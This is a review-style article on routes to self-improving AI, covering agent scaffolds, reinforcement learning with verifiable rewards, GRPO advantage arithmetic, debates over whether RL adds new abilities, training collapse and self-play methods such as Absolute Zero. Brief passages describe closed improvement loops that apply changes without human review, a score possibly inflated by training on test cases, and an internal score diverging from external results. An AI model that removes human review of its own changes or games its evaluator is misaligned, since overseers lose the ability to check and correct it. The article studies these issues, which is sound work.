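# Trial-and-error learning and self-written code as routes to self-improving AI

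## What it means for an AI system to improve itself

An artificial intelligence (AI) system improves itself when it does part of the work of producing a better version of itself. The two main routes are learning by trial and error and writing code. In trial-and-error learning, the system acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In the second route, it writes and revises computer code, including the code it runs on. Both ideas are old. Arthur Samuel's checkers program was learning from its games by 1959, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In the 2020s, language models became good enough at programming to take on some of this work in practice.

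### The parts of an agent

A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. Training sets the numbers inside it, called weights, which determine what the model produces for a given input. On its own, a model takes in text, returns text and keeps no record of the exchange. An agent is the same model run in a loop. It observes something, takes an action such as running a program or opening a file, sees the result, and repeats these steps until it stops. The software that runs this loop is called the scaffold, or "harness" in many papers. It contains the model's standing instructions (prompts), its memory, its tools and the control code that connects them.

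Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time $t$ as a pair:

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Sigma$ for the scaffold, which consists of prompts $p$, memory $m$, tools $\mathcal{T}$ and the remaining control logic $g$. An agent also has a working state, such as the conversation so far or a half-finished plan. Ren and colleagues leave this state out of the pair $(\theta, \Sigma)$ because it normally vanishes when the task ends.

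A lasting change can therefore be made to the weights or to the scaffold. A change to the weights takes the agent from $(\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$ to $(\theta_{t+1}, \Sigma_t)$. It shifts a great many numbers slightly, and nobody can simply read off what the system has learned. A change to the scaffold takes the agent from $(\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$ to $(\theta_t, \Sigma_{t+1})$. It might be one added instruction to run the tests before reporting success, which an engineer can read and delete. Weight changes are slower and more expensive, and they affect behaviour across many tasks.

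Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, changed both an agent's scaffold and its model's weights on a single task, naming the correct charge out of 191 from the facts of a Chinese criminal case. The agent ran on the open model gpt-oss-120b and began at about 13.5% correct. A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the logs of each run and rewrote the scaffold, which raised accuracy to 50.0% before it levelled off. Much of this was ordinary engineering, since the rewritten agent relied on a conventional statistical text classifier and the edits tuned its settings. The loop then switched to reinforcement learning on the weights and reached 70.1%. That figure may be inflated, because the training attempts ran against the same test cases used for the final score.

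### Proposing, testing and keeping

Most self-improving systems run some version of one loop: something proposes a change, something tests it, and the change either stays or goes. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, write it in two steps. The agent works on a task and leaves behind a record of its actions, $\tau_t$, and some feedback, $f_t$. An update mechanism $\mathcal{U}$ turns these into a candidate:

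$$\widetilde{A}_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(A_t, \tau_t, f_t)$$

The tilde marks a version that exists but has not yet replaced the old one. Then comes the decision:

$$A_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \widetilde{A}_{t+1} & \text{if the candidate passes} \\ A_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The evaluator is whatever scores the candidate. It can be a suite of program tests, a proof checker, another model or a person. Researchers often use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Only the evaluator determines what counts as "better" in the loop, which is why *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) includes the evaluator in its definition of self-improvement.

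The same loop can run without improving the agent. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a test that each new Claude model takes. The model receives code that trains a small neural network and has to make it run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. This improves the training code but doesn't change Claude. Zhou and colleagues insist on this distinction between an agent and what it produces, which is easy to miss when both consist of code.

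In the self-improvement loop, trial and error tests whether a change works, which requires a score but no theory of why it works. In reinforcement learning, it also determines the change itself. The agent tries many actions, and a fixed formula adjusts the model's weights to make the ones that scored well more likely. Code generation is another way to propose changes. A model that can program can draft a change to anything that exists as code, such as a tool, a memory system or the script that will train its successor. Such changes can also alter what there is to learn. Standard reinforcement learning assumes a fixed set of possible actions, as Ren and colleagues point out, whereas a new tool adds to that set. But plausible code often fails when it runs, so trial and error is still needed to find out which generated code works.

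Each route can also contribute to the other. In SEAL, a 2025 system, a model writes its own training data, so its output changes its weights. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) treats SEAL as a boundary case for this reason, and notes that the system's performance on earlier tasks declined as the edits accumulated.

### Learning, self-modification, self-improvement and recursion

*Learning* is a lasting change in behaviour that comes from experience, while the learning rule itself stays fixed. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish learning from spending more computation on an answer. A model that answers a question many times and takes the most common result may well do better on that question, but this isn't learning, because the model is unchanged afterwards.

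*Self-modification* is a change a system makes to its own code or weights that persists into its later operation. The change need not be an improvement. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of computer viruses that rewrite their own code to escape detection without changing what they do.

*Self-improvement* means that a system helps produce a better version of itself, where an evaluator defines "better". The system may do only part of the work, and the better version may be a separate successor rather than a modified original.

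*Recursive self-improvement* is self-improvement in which the improved system is also better at making the next improvement. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, call the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes the "improver". In their account, self-improvement is recursive only if the improver itself can be revised and later rounds use the revised version. A fixed improver can produce stronger agents for many generations without any recursion.

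*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reduces the difference to a pair of questions: does the system act better, and does the new procedure teach better? The second one calls for a controlled comparison. Take one starting learner $L_0$, train it once with the old procedure $P$ and once with the new procedure $P'$, give both the same resources, and measure the performance $J$ of what comes out. The procedure has improved if

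$$J(P'(L_0)) > J(P(L_0))$$

Liu and colleagues report two comparisons of roughly this kind. MetaRSI-v1, a system that revises its own policies for changing data, scaffold and weights, gained 7.2 points in its second round with the revised improver and 4.9 with the old one, from the same starting point. The matched budget did not include the resources used to revise the improver, and the gains shrank from round to round on both paths. The other experiment, AIDE², compared a research agent that the system had discovered with the original agent, using each as the improver. After three runs each, they finished at about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show which was the better improver. The MetaRSI-v1 result is an instance of self-improvement as defined here, but only in one setting. It does not show a general capacity, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that no deployed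 system has convincingly achieved one.

### Five hard cases

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and switches the heater on or off. This is feedback, which Norbert Wiener's cybernetics made central to the study of adaptive behaviour in the 1940s. Feedback alone is none of the four things above. The heater's behaviour varies from minute to minute, but the rule that links temperature to switch is the same after ten years. If the thermostat has a "self", it is that rule, and nothing ever proposes a change to it. Only the person who turns the dial judges the result. A thermostat that records when the household is out and builds a schedule from this does learn, but its method of learning was set at the factory and doesn't change.

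A chess program that adjusts its scoring of positions after each game is learning in the full sense. It is also modifying itself, because the adjustments persist, and if it then wins more games, it has improved itself. Ren and colleagues would dispute that last claim, since they class Samuel's checkers program as a learning system but not a self-improving one because its learning algorithm never changed. This is stricter than their own equations, which allow any lasting update caused by the agent's experience, even one carried out by a fixed outside procedure. Under the definitions used here, a program with a fixed learning algorithm can improve itself, but not recursively, because it gets better at chess without getting better at learning chess. Self-play complicates this slightly, since a stronger program gives itself stronger opponents, but the program still learns from those games by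 the rule its programmers wrote.

A compiler translates the source code that people write into machine instructions, and an optimising compiler looks for faster instructions that do the same job. Given its own source code, it produces a faster copy of itself. Yampolskiy's illustrative figures are a gain of perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. The system being improved is clearly the compiler itself, and improvement is measured by speed, provided the new version still translates every program correctly. The process is recursive in a limited sense, because the faster copy does the next round of optimising in less time. But the copy contains no new optimisations, so the gains soon stop. Yampolskiy keeps the word "recursive" for systems that escape diminishing returns. It seems better to leave that condition out of the definition, because whether returns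 diminish is an empirical question.

Now suppose an agent fails a task because it never ran the tests, and adds a line to its own prompt telling it to do so. If the line disappears with the conversation, only the working state has changed. If the line stays, the agent has modified itself, in the $p$ component of $\Sigma$. Zhou and colleagues set four conditions before they will call such an edit self-evolution:

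- The edit has to fall on an identifiable part of the agent, as opposed to its work product.
- It has to come from the agent's own experience and feedback.
- Later work has to make actual use of it.
- The agent then has to do better than it did without the edit.

Promising cases tend to fail the last condition. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark of "skills", instruction files that an agent loads when it needs them. Skills that people wrote raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills that language models wrote brought no measurable gain. The self in this case is the pair $(\theta, \Sigma)$, and improvement is measured by whatever scores the later tasks. An agent that judges its own edit by rereading it has not really tested it. The process becomes recursive when the edited text also governs how the agent makes further edits. Promptbreeder, for example, evolves its task prompts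 together with the "mutation prompts" that tell the model how to alter them. The system can then revise its own method of improvement, but showing that the revised method is better still takes a controlled comparison.

The last case is a company whose AI writes the code that trains its next model. Anthropic is an example, since Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. Claude's weights do not change while it does this work, its successor has separate weights, and people still choose the goals. The "self" being improved can therefore hardly be the single model, and has to be something like the whole research organisation, including its agents, staff, automated tests and computers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) agrees that recursive improvement need not mean one AI rewriting itself, but says that anyone who claims autonomous recursive improvement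 should specify how much people do and where.

Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, thinks the wider usage is too broad. When the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the idea in 2008, he meant an AI rewriting the algorithm it was running on. Lermen argues that current models have no special insight into their own workings, so a model that prepares training data for its successor is working on a black box, much as a human researcher would. Lermen therefore expects slower feedback and a greater risk that goals drift from one generation to the next. The disagreement is partly about words. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, lists decades of definitions, including two from Anthropic's Jack Clark. In Clark's "maximalist" sense, an AI designs its own successor, while in his "prosaic" sense, AI labs become more productive and the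 gains compound. On the definitions used here, Anthropic is a case of self-improvement by people and AI together, and it is recursive to the extent that each model makes the next one easier to build. Anthropic reserves the term for a fully autonomous system and writes that "we are not there yet".

### How much people take part

When the "self" that improves is taken to be a whole company, it is easy to overlook who or what judges the improvements. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to, and argues that a claim of self-improvement is only as good as the automated signal that replaces a person's judgement on a particular task. How much people still judge therefore matters, and Chen and colleagues distinguish three degrees. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change, as when a programmer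 approves an AI's edits one at a time. With a human on the loop, tests or a reward model score the changes automatically, and people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review.

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and placed nearly all of them in the middle class. "Nearly all" is their wording, and a single annotator handled the classification and its corrections, so the finding is best read as a broad judgement about the field. It also partly reflects how research works, since anyone who publishes an experiment has looked at the results, and the survey could not cover work that AI companies chose not to publish. The survey found that systems were also moving towards the middle from the more autonomous side. Early systems often had a model criticise and correct its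 own reasoning with no outside check, which frequently failed and sometimes made answers worse. Most newer ones use a test, a search result or some other external signal.

Closed loops, with no person involved, do exist. A-Evolve-Training, one system in the survey, ran all of post-training (the stage after a model's initial training on text) for a model with 30 billion weights. Over several weeks and four rounds, it proposed changes to the data and training recipe, launched the runs, evaluated the results and selected which changes to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, its internal score began reaching new highs while its external score stayed flat, and the system began treating a high internal score as evidence against a candidate.

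People had still chosen the objective and what the system could try. Chen and colleagues call improvement "bounded" when it is judged by a fixed outside evaluator, no matter how few people supervise the system. They call a system "open-ended" only if it also rewrites the criteria by which it judges itself. Very little of the work they surveyed is open-ended.

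## Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is the simplest way for a system to improve against a fixed outside evaluator. It is the method behind game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. Since 2024 it has also become the standard way to train a model that continues text to solve mathematics problems, write working programs and carry out long tasks as an agent.

### From a reward to a change in the weights

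The basic setting has a few standard parts, which *SERO* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, sets out in the usual notation. At each step $t$ the learner observes a state $s_t$. For a chess program this is the position on the board, and for a coding agent it is the files and command output seen so far. The learner takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a reward $r_t$ and the next state. The learner's *policy*, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state, and $\theta$ again stands for the weights. One complete run is a trajectory $\tau$, also known as a rollout, and its *return* is the reward added up over the run:

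$$R(\tau) = \sum_t r_t$$

Training searches for the weights with the highest average return. The learner only finds out about actions it tries, so it has to balance trying new actions (exploration) against repeating ones that have worked (exploitation). A chess program that has won with one opening can keep playing it and never discover a better one, or it can experiment and lose games it would have won. Another problem is credit assignment. A coding agent may take a hundred actions and receive a single score at the end, which doesn't identify the action that decided the result.

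The policy-gradient method handles both problems crudely but effectively. In the version that Ronald Williams published in 1992, known as REINFORCE, each run changes the weights as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \,\big(R(\tau) - b\big) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make action $a_t$ more likely. The baseline $b$ is roughly the return the learner usually gets, so the bracket, called the advantage, is positive for a run that went better than usual and negative for one that went worse. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The update makes every action in a good run a little more likely and every action in a bad run a little less likely, so it reinforces a blunder in a winning game along with the good moves. Over many games this mostly averages out, because good moves turn up more often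 in wins than in losses.

The formula uses the gradient of the policy but not of the reward, so the evaluator can be any program that returns a number, including a test suite that returns only pass or fail.

### Rewards that a program can check

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model already assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it is itself the policy. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a verifier. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the verifier as a function $\mathcal{V}(x, y)$ that returns 1 if the response $y$ to the prompt $x$ ends in the correct answer and 0 if it does not. Training then maximises the average share of correct answers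 over a set of prompts $\mathcal{D}$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\mathcal{V}(x, y)\big]$$

In mathematics the verifier compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs tests. It usually doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says such rewards take little computation, are repeatable and are hard to game, provided that passing the check is the same as doing the task.

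The remaining ingredient is the baseline. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second neural network to estimate it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops that network and compares several attempts at the same problem. If the model makes $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, attempt $i$ has the advantage

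$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward, $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt has an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The update makes every token in the two correct attempts more likely and every token in the other six less likely. Other results for a group of eight work out as follows:

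| Correct attempts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none wrong |

When success is rare, training strongly reinforces each successful attempt. If a group of attempts contains no successes, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a zero-advantage group and note that it is most common on the problems where the model most needs to learn something new. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 tries, a group of eight attempts contains a success with probability $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8%, so it takes about 125 groups on average to get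 one with a success. The model also learns nothing from a problem it always solves, because every reward again equals the mean.

### The cost of a trial

Waiting for a one-in-a-thousand success is reasonable if each attempt is quick. Ten thousand trials take less than three hours at one second each, but about 27 years at one day each. Running trials in parallel helps, but each update has to wait for the results of its batch. If the 10,000 trials are split into 100 batches of 100, day-long trials still take 100 days, however many laboratories take part.

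Trial-and-error learning works best where feedback is fast and reliable, as in board games, mathematics with known answers and, above all, programming. In their survey, Chen and colleagues say that outside feedback is easiest to get and clearest for code. In fields such as drug testing, farming and education, a single trial can take months or years. Even a fast trial isn't enough if the score is noisy. A trade can settle within minutes, but its profit may reflect random market movements rather than the quality of the strategy.

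Another advantage of software is that a computer can save its exact state and return to it later, while a chemist can't restore a spoiled sample. Simulators bring some of software's speed to physical tasks, but the learner then learns how the simulator behaves, including its errors.

Salvaggio warns that stronger performance on checkable tasks does not imply progress on everything else a system would need to improve itself. That seems right, but programming is the most favoured field and AI systems are largely built from code, so the bias towards programming is unusually useful for self-improvement.

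### From DeepSeek-R1 to long agent tasks

RLVR became widely known in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, the company applied reinforcement learning to a base model without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. The model learned to try alternatives and check its own work, although the reward depended only on the final answer and its format. *Nature* published the research that September. R1 is old by late-2026 standards, but DeepSeek published its training method and weights, and many groups copied the method. Salvaggio credits RLVR with much of the improvement that users noticed in early 2025.

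Researchers next asked how far more computation would improve trial-and-error learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted S-shaped curves to the pass rate, which rise slowly at first, then steeply, then level off as computation grows. In Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), scores on the training problems rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and accuracy also grows smoothly on tasks the model had not trained on. These results are compatible, because *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a straight line as an approximation to the part of the S-curve before the plateau. Meta's plot could therefore come from a run that stopped before its ceiling, and it can't show where the ceiling is.

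Shen and colleagues also measured how much the starting point matters. They trained small models, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, on records of human chess games and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models that had seen more games learned faster from the puzzles under the same learning rule. As the total training budget grew, the best share to devote to reinforcement learning also grew, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-weight model.

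Much of the work in 2026 has gone into agent tasks, where a single attempt can take many steps. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives unusually detailed figures. Xiaomi's larger model has about a trillion weights. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts of roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each. Over the run, the model's score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. The reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million, of which 43.8% went to generating the attempts, 43.5% to updating the weights and 12.7% to grading. Xiaomi discarded groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, for the reason given above. It also used a more elaborate grader, which compared the solutions that passed the tests and gave higher rewards to better and shorter ones.

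Long tasks make trials slower and successes rarer. *WAR* (2026) describes how a few very long attempts can leave many processors idle, because training can't move on until the last attempt finishes. A small mistake can also ruin an attempt that had gone well for hours. In *SPROUT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) save the agent's context and its computing environment partway through, then start several new attempts from that point. On three benchmarks of long coding tasks, their method scored 13.9 points higher than standard GRPO, and each training step took 39.5% less time.

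The learning rule has changed much less than the scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) deliberately kept to established training algorithms and focused on generating tasks, environments and checks. It attributes essentially all of the gains from this stage to these tasks, environments and checks.

### New abilities or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If it only improves reliability, a system could improve itself this way only until it solved those problems consistently.

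In April 2025 Yue and colleagues argued for sharpening. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and measured pass@$k$, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving the problem within $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while the same measure with hundreds of attempts shows how many problems it can solve at all. The study compared base models, mostly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights, to versions of the same models after reinforcement learning, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

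With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. The base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

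A made-up example shows how training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@100. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but average pass@100 falls from over 99% to 50%.

With so many attempts, the base model could reach some correct answers by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 such problems from one benchmark, the base model had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning. Guessing also can't explain the similar pattern in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests. The evidence on whether the base model would be likely to write the trained model's answers is weaker, because that test used only two problems.

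Part of the narrowing comes from the reward. A model that gives the same correct solution every time gets the same reward as one that spreads its answers over ten correct solutions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows mathematically how, under realistic conditions, pressure for a higher success rate can concentrate a model on fewer and fewer valid answers.

Researchers replying in 2026 mostly accept the measurements but question the conclusion. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that a 7-billion-weight model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but this didn't show in the average because a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved. They argue that most practice goes to the wrong problems. A model that succeeds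 once in eight attempts is already almost certain to succeed within 256, so more practice on that problem can't improve pass@256 but can reduce variety. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The model could learn from these problems because every wrong answer received a reward of −1, even when all eight attempts failed, which pushed it away from its usual mistakes. However, failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

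The result also depends on the task. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found the same pattern as Yue and colleagues in most of their mathematics tests. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues also sorted answers by strategy. The trained model used fewer strategies per question on average, 2.66 against 3.24, yet 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers is a small sample, since a strategy that the base model uses 1% of the time would be missing from 85% of such samples. The paper also shows that making rare strategies more common can widen coverage without creating new ones.

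Chess allows a closer look because researchers can inspect the probability a model assigns to each move. Shen and colleagues found that, on hard puzzles, training made models more likely to play correct moves that they had almost never played before. It also made some wrong moves more likely, and pass@16 stayed mostly flat in the larger models. Whether playing a move often instead of almost never counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but the practical effect for users is much the same.

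When a model never solves a problem on its own, outside help can supply a solution for it to learn from. Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of training. In each round, a teacher wrote solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of the model's ability, and they trained the model on those solutions before applying reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. But the new solutions came from the teacher, so the result fits the 2025 finding that imitating a stronger model extends what a weaker one can solve.

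*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) gives the most detailed accounting, comparing 20 released models with the models they started from. Yang splits each gain in pass@1 into three parts, which are finishing an answer before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished eight times and got wrong every time. Most of the change came from finishing when the token limit was tight, and from being right more often when the starting model had enough tokens. The third part, which Yang calls reach, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the answers.

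The evidence so far favours a modest version of the 2025 claim, in which most of the gain is in reliability, with some real extension of ability where success was rare but possible. Better reliability can make an agent able to do long tasks without learning any single step that it couldn't do before. If a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each right 90% of the time, it finishes the whole task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time.

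These comparisons also cover models of at most 32 billion weights, and mostly questions that a model answers in one go. Agents receive new information from their environment as they work, and Yue and colleagues suggested this interaction as a possible way past the limit they had found. Xiaomi's results show large gains on agent tasks, but they don't include the comparison over hundreds of attempts needed to tell whether agents can get past that limit.

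### Scores that climb and then collapse

Even a correct reward does not guarantee that training will keep improving a model. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-weight model on competitive programming problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, but by step 200 it had fallen close to zero, even though the tasks and the reward had not changed.

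Lin used that single run to show the shape of the curve. The same rise and fall appeared in shorter runs, each a chain of ten 20-step campaigns, repeated with two model sizes and several random seeds. Lin interprets this to mean that early updates strengthen useful habits the model already has, while later ones narrow it around brittle patterns and overwrite its general ability to write code. Penalties for moving too far from the earlier weights did not prevent the collapse. GRPO helped. The 7-billion-weight model averaged 20.7% at the end of the chain with GRPO, against 11.8% with plain REINFORCE. But under both methods the score fell about 17 points from its peak within each campaign.

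*LEGO-RL* (2026) documents another collapse, in a coding agent whose average training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 over 29 steps. Its score on held-out tasks also fell. In a typical late attempt, the model wrote its commands out as text instead of calling the tool to run them. Soon, in nearly every group, all the attempts failed. When that happens, the advantages are zero, so the reward gives no signal to move the model back towards what used to work.

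*What Broke & Why* recommends graded rewards because partial credit lets the model learn from gradual improvement, which pass-or-fail scoring does not reward. For code, this could mean rewarding the share of tests passed. But Lin cites a 2025 result in which the early advantage of such rewards usually disappeared as training went on. Partial credit can get learning started, but it doesn't necessarily keep it stable. In Lin's experiments, the simpler method of stopping shortly after the expected peak and continuing from the best saved version worked about as well as GRPO. With three random seeds, this left the 7-billion-weight model at 22.2%.

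### What this kind of learning leaves fixed

The decision to stop a run and go back to an earlier version comes from outside the learning rule. Reinforcement learning changes the weights $\theta$ at every step, but the update formula, the set of tasks $\mathcal{D}$ and the verifier $\mathcal{V}$ normally stay the same throughout the run. People, or software they have written, choose all three.

A model can learn faster as it improves, even with a fixed rule. If its success rate on a hard task rises from 0.1% to 5%, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains a success rises from 0.8% to 34%. But the training signal runs out on easy tasks. In the overtraining experiments, Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that problems the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% of the training weight to 64.3%. A model therefore gets a limited boost from a fixed set of tasks, then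 learns less and less from them.

The model also does not learn how to train models. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes training pipelines that preserve a model's learned behaviour from one campaign to the next but accumulate no knowledge of how to run the next campaign better. Improving the learning rule requires a separate process, and so does supplying new tasks once the old ones are too easy. Self-play has long partly solved the shortage of tasks for game-playing programs.

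## Systems that set their own tasks and make their own training data

Self-play is training in which a system supplies its own opponents or problems. In a game, the same program plays both sides. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) treats this as a typical case of self-improvement because the program can generate any number of games and use the winner of each as feedback.

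The opponent also has to be about as strong as the learner. If the learner loses every game, as a beginner does against a grandmaster, or wins every game, the results don't distinguish good play from bad. If the learner wins with probability $p$ and there are no draws, the variance of the result is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when one side wins 99% of the time. Playing against a copy of itself keeps the learner's odds near even as it improves, because the copy improves too.

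The best-known example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone, starting with random moves. Before each move it searched ahead, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who was winning. The search usually found a better move than the network would have picked on its own. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the result of the game, which made the next search stronger. Within 24 hours of training, AlphaZero could beat a leading program in each game.

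Board games made this unusually easy. A computer can simulate the rules exactly and play millions of games quickly. The rules also determine the winner, so the score always matches the goal. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent that plays to win exposes the learner's weaknesses. Good play also follows entirely from the rules. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, note that brute-force search could in principle solve Go.

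Mathematics has no opponent to provide challenges at the right level, so language models need another source of problems and a way to check the answers.

### Learning from its own answers

STaR, a method from 2022, starts from problems with known answers. The model writes out its reasoning for each one, a program discards every attempt that ends in a wrong answer, and the model trains on the rest. The improved model then tries again and may solve some problems it failed before. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues show in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) that a close relative of this method approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0. Wrong attempts get a reward of 0, so they don't contribute to the update.

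STaR's filter also keeps solutions that reach the right answer by luck. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a 2024 system, ReST-MCTS*, that scores the intermediate steps to exclude them. Both systems still need problems and answers from outside.

Self-rewarding language models, also from 2024, don't need known answers. The model writes several responses to a prompt, grades them itself, and trains to prefer the ones it graded higher. This also works for tasks such as writing an essay, where no program can check the result. Judging is often easier than writing, and the model's judging can improve along with its responses. But Zweiger and colleagues think such methods are limited by how well the model can already judge. For example, a model that gives poorly argued essays high grades because they sound confident will train itself to write more essays like them.

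### One round of Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single language model both propose tasks and solve them, with a different prompt for each role, and used Python to check the tasks. Every task consists of a program, an input and the output the program gives for that input. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.

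A round that asks for the output goes as follows:

1. The proposer sees several earlier tasks and writes a new program and input, with an instruction to make them different.
2. Python runs the program twice. The system rejects the task if the program crashes, uses a forbidden software package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise, the output becomes the correct answer.
3. The solver makes several attempts at the task, and Python checks each answer.
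4. The solver receives a reward for correct answers, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones. The proposer receives a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights using the rewards from both roles.

If $\bar{r}$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

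A task that the solver always gets right earns nothing, and neither does one that it never gets right. In between, harder tasks earn more, but a very hard task will often produce no successes at all. If the solver succeeds with probability $p$ on each of $n$ attempts, the proposer's average reward works out as

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

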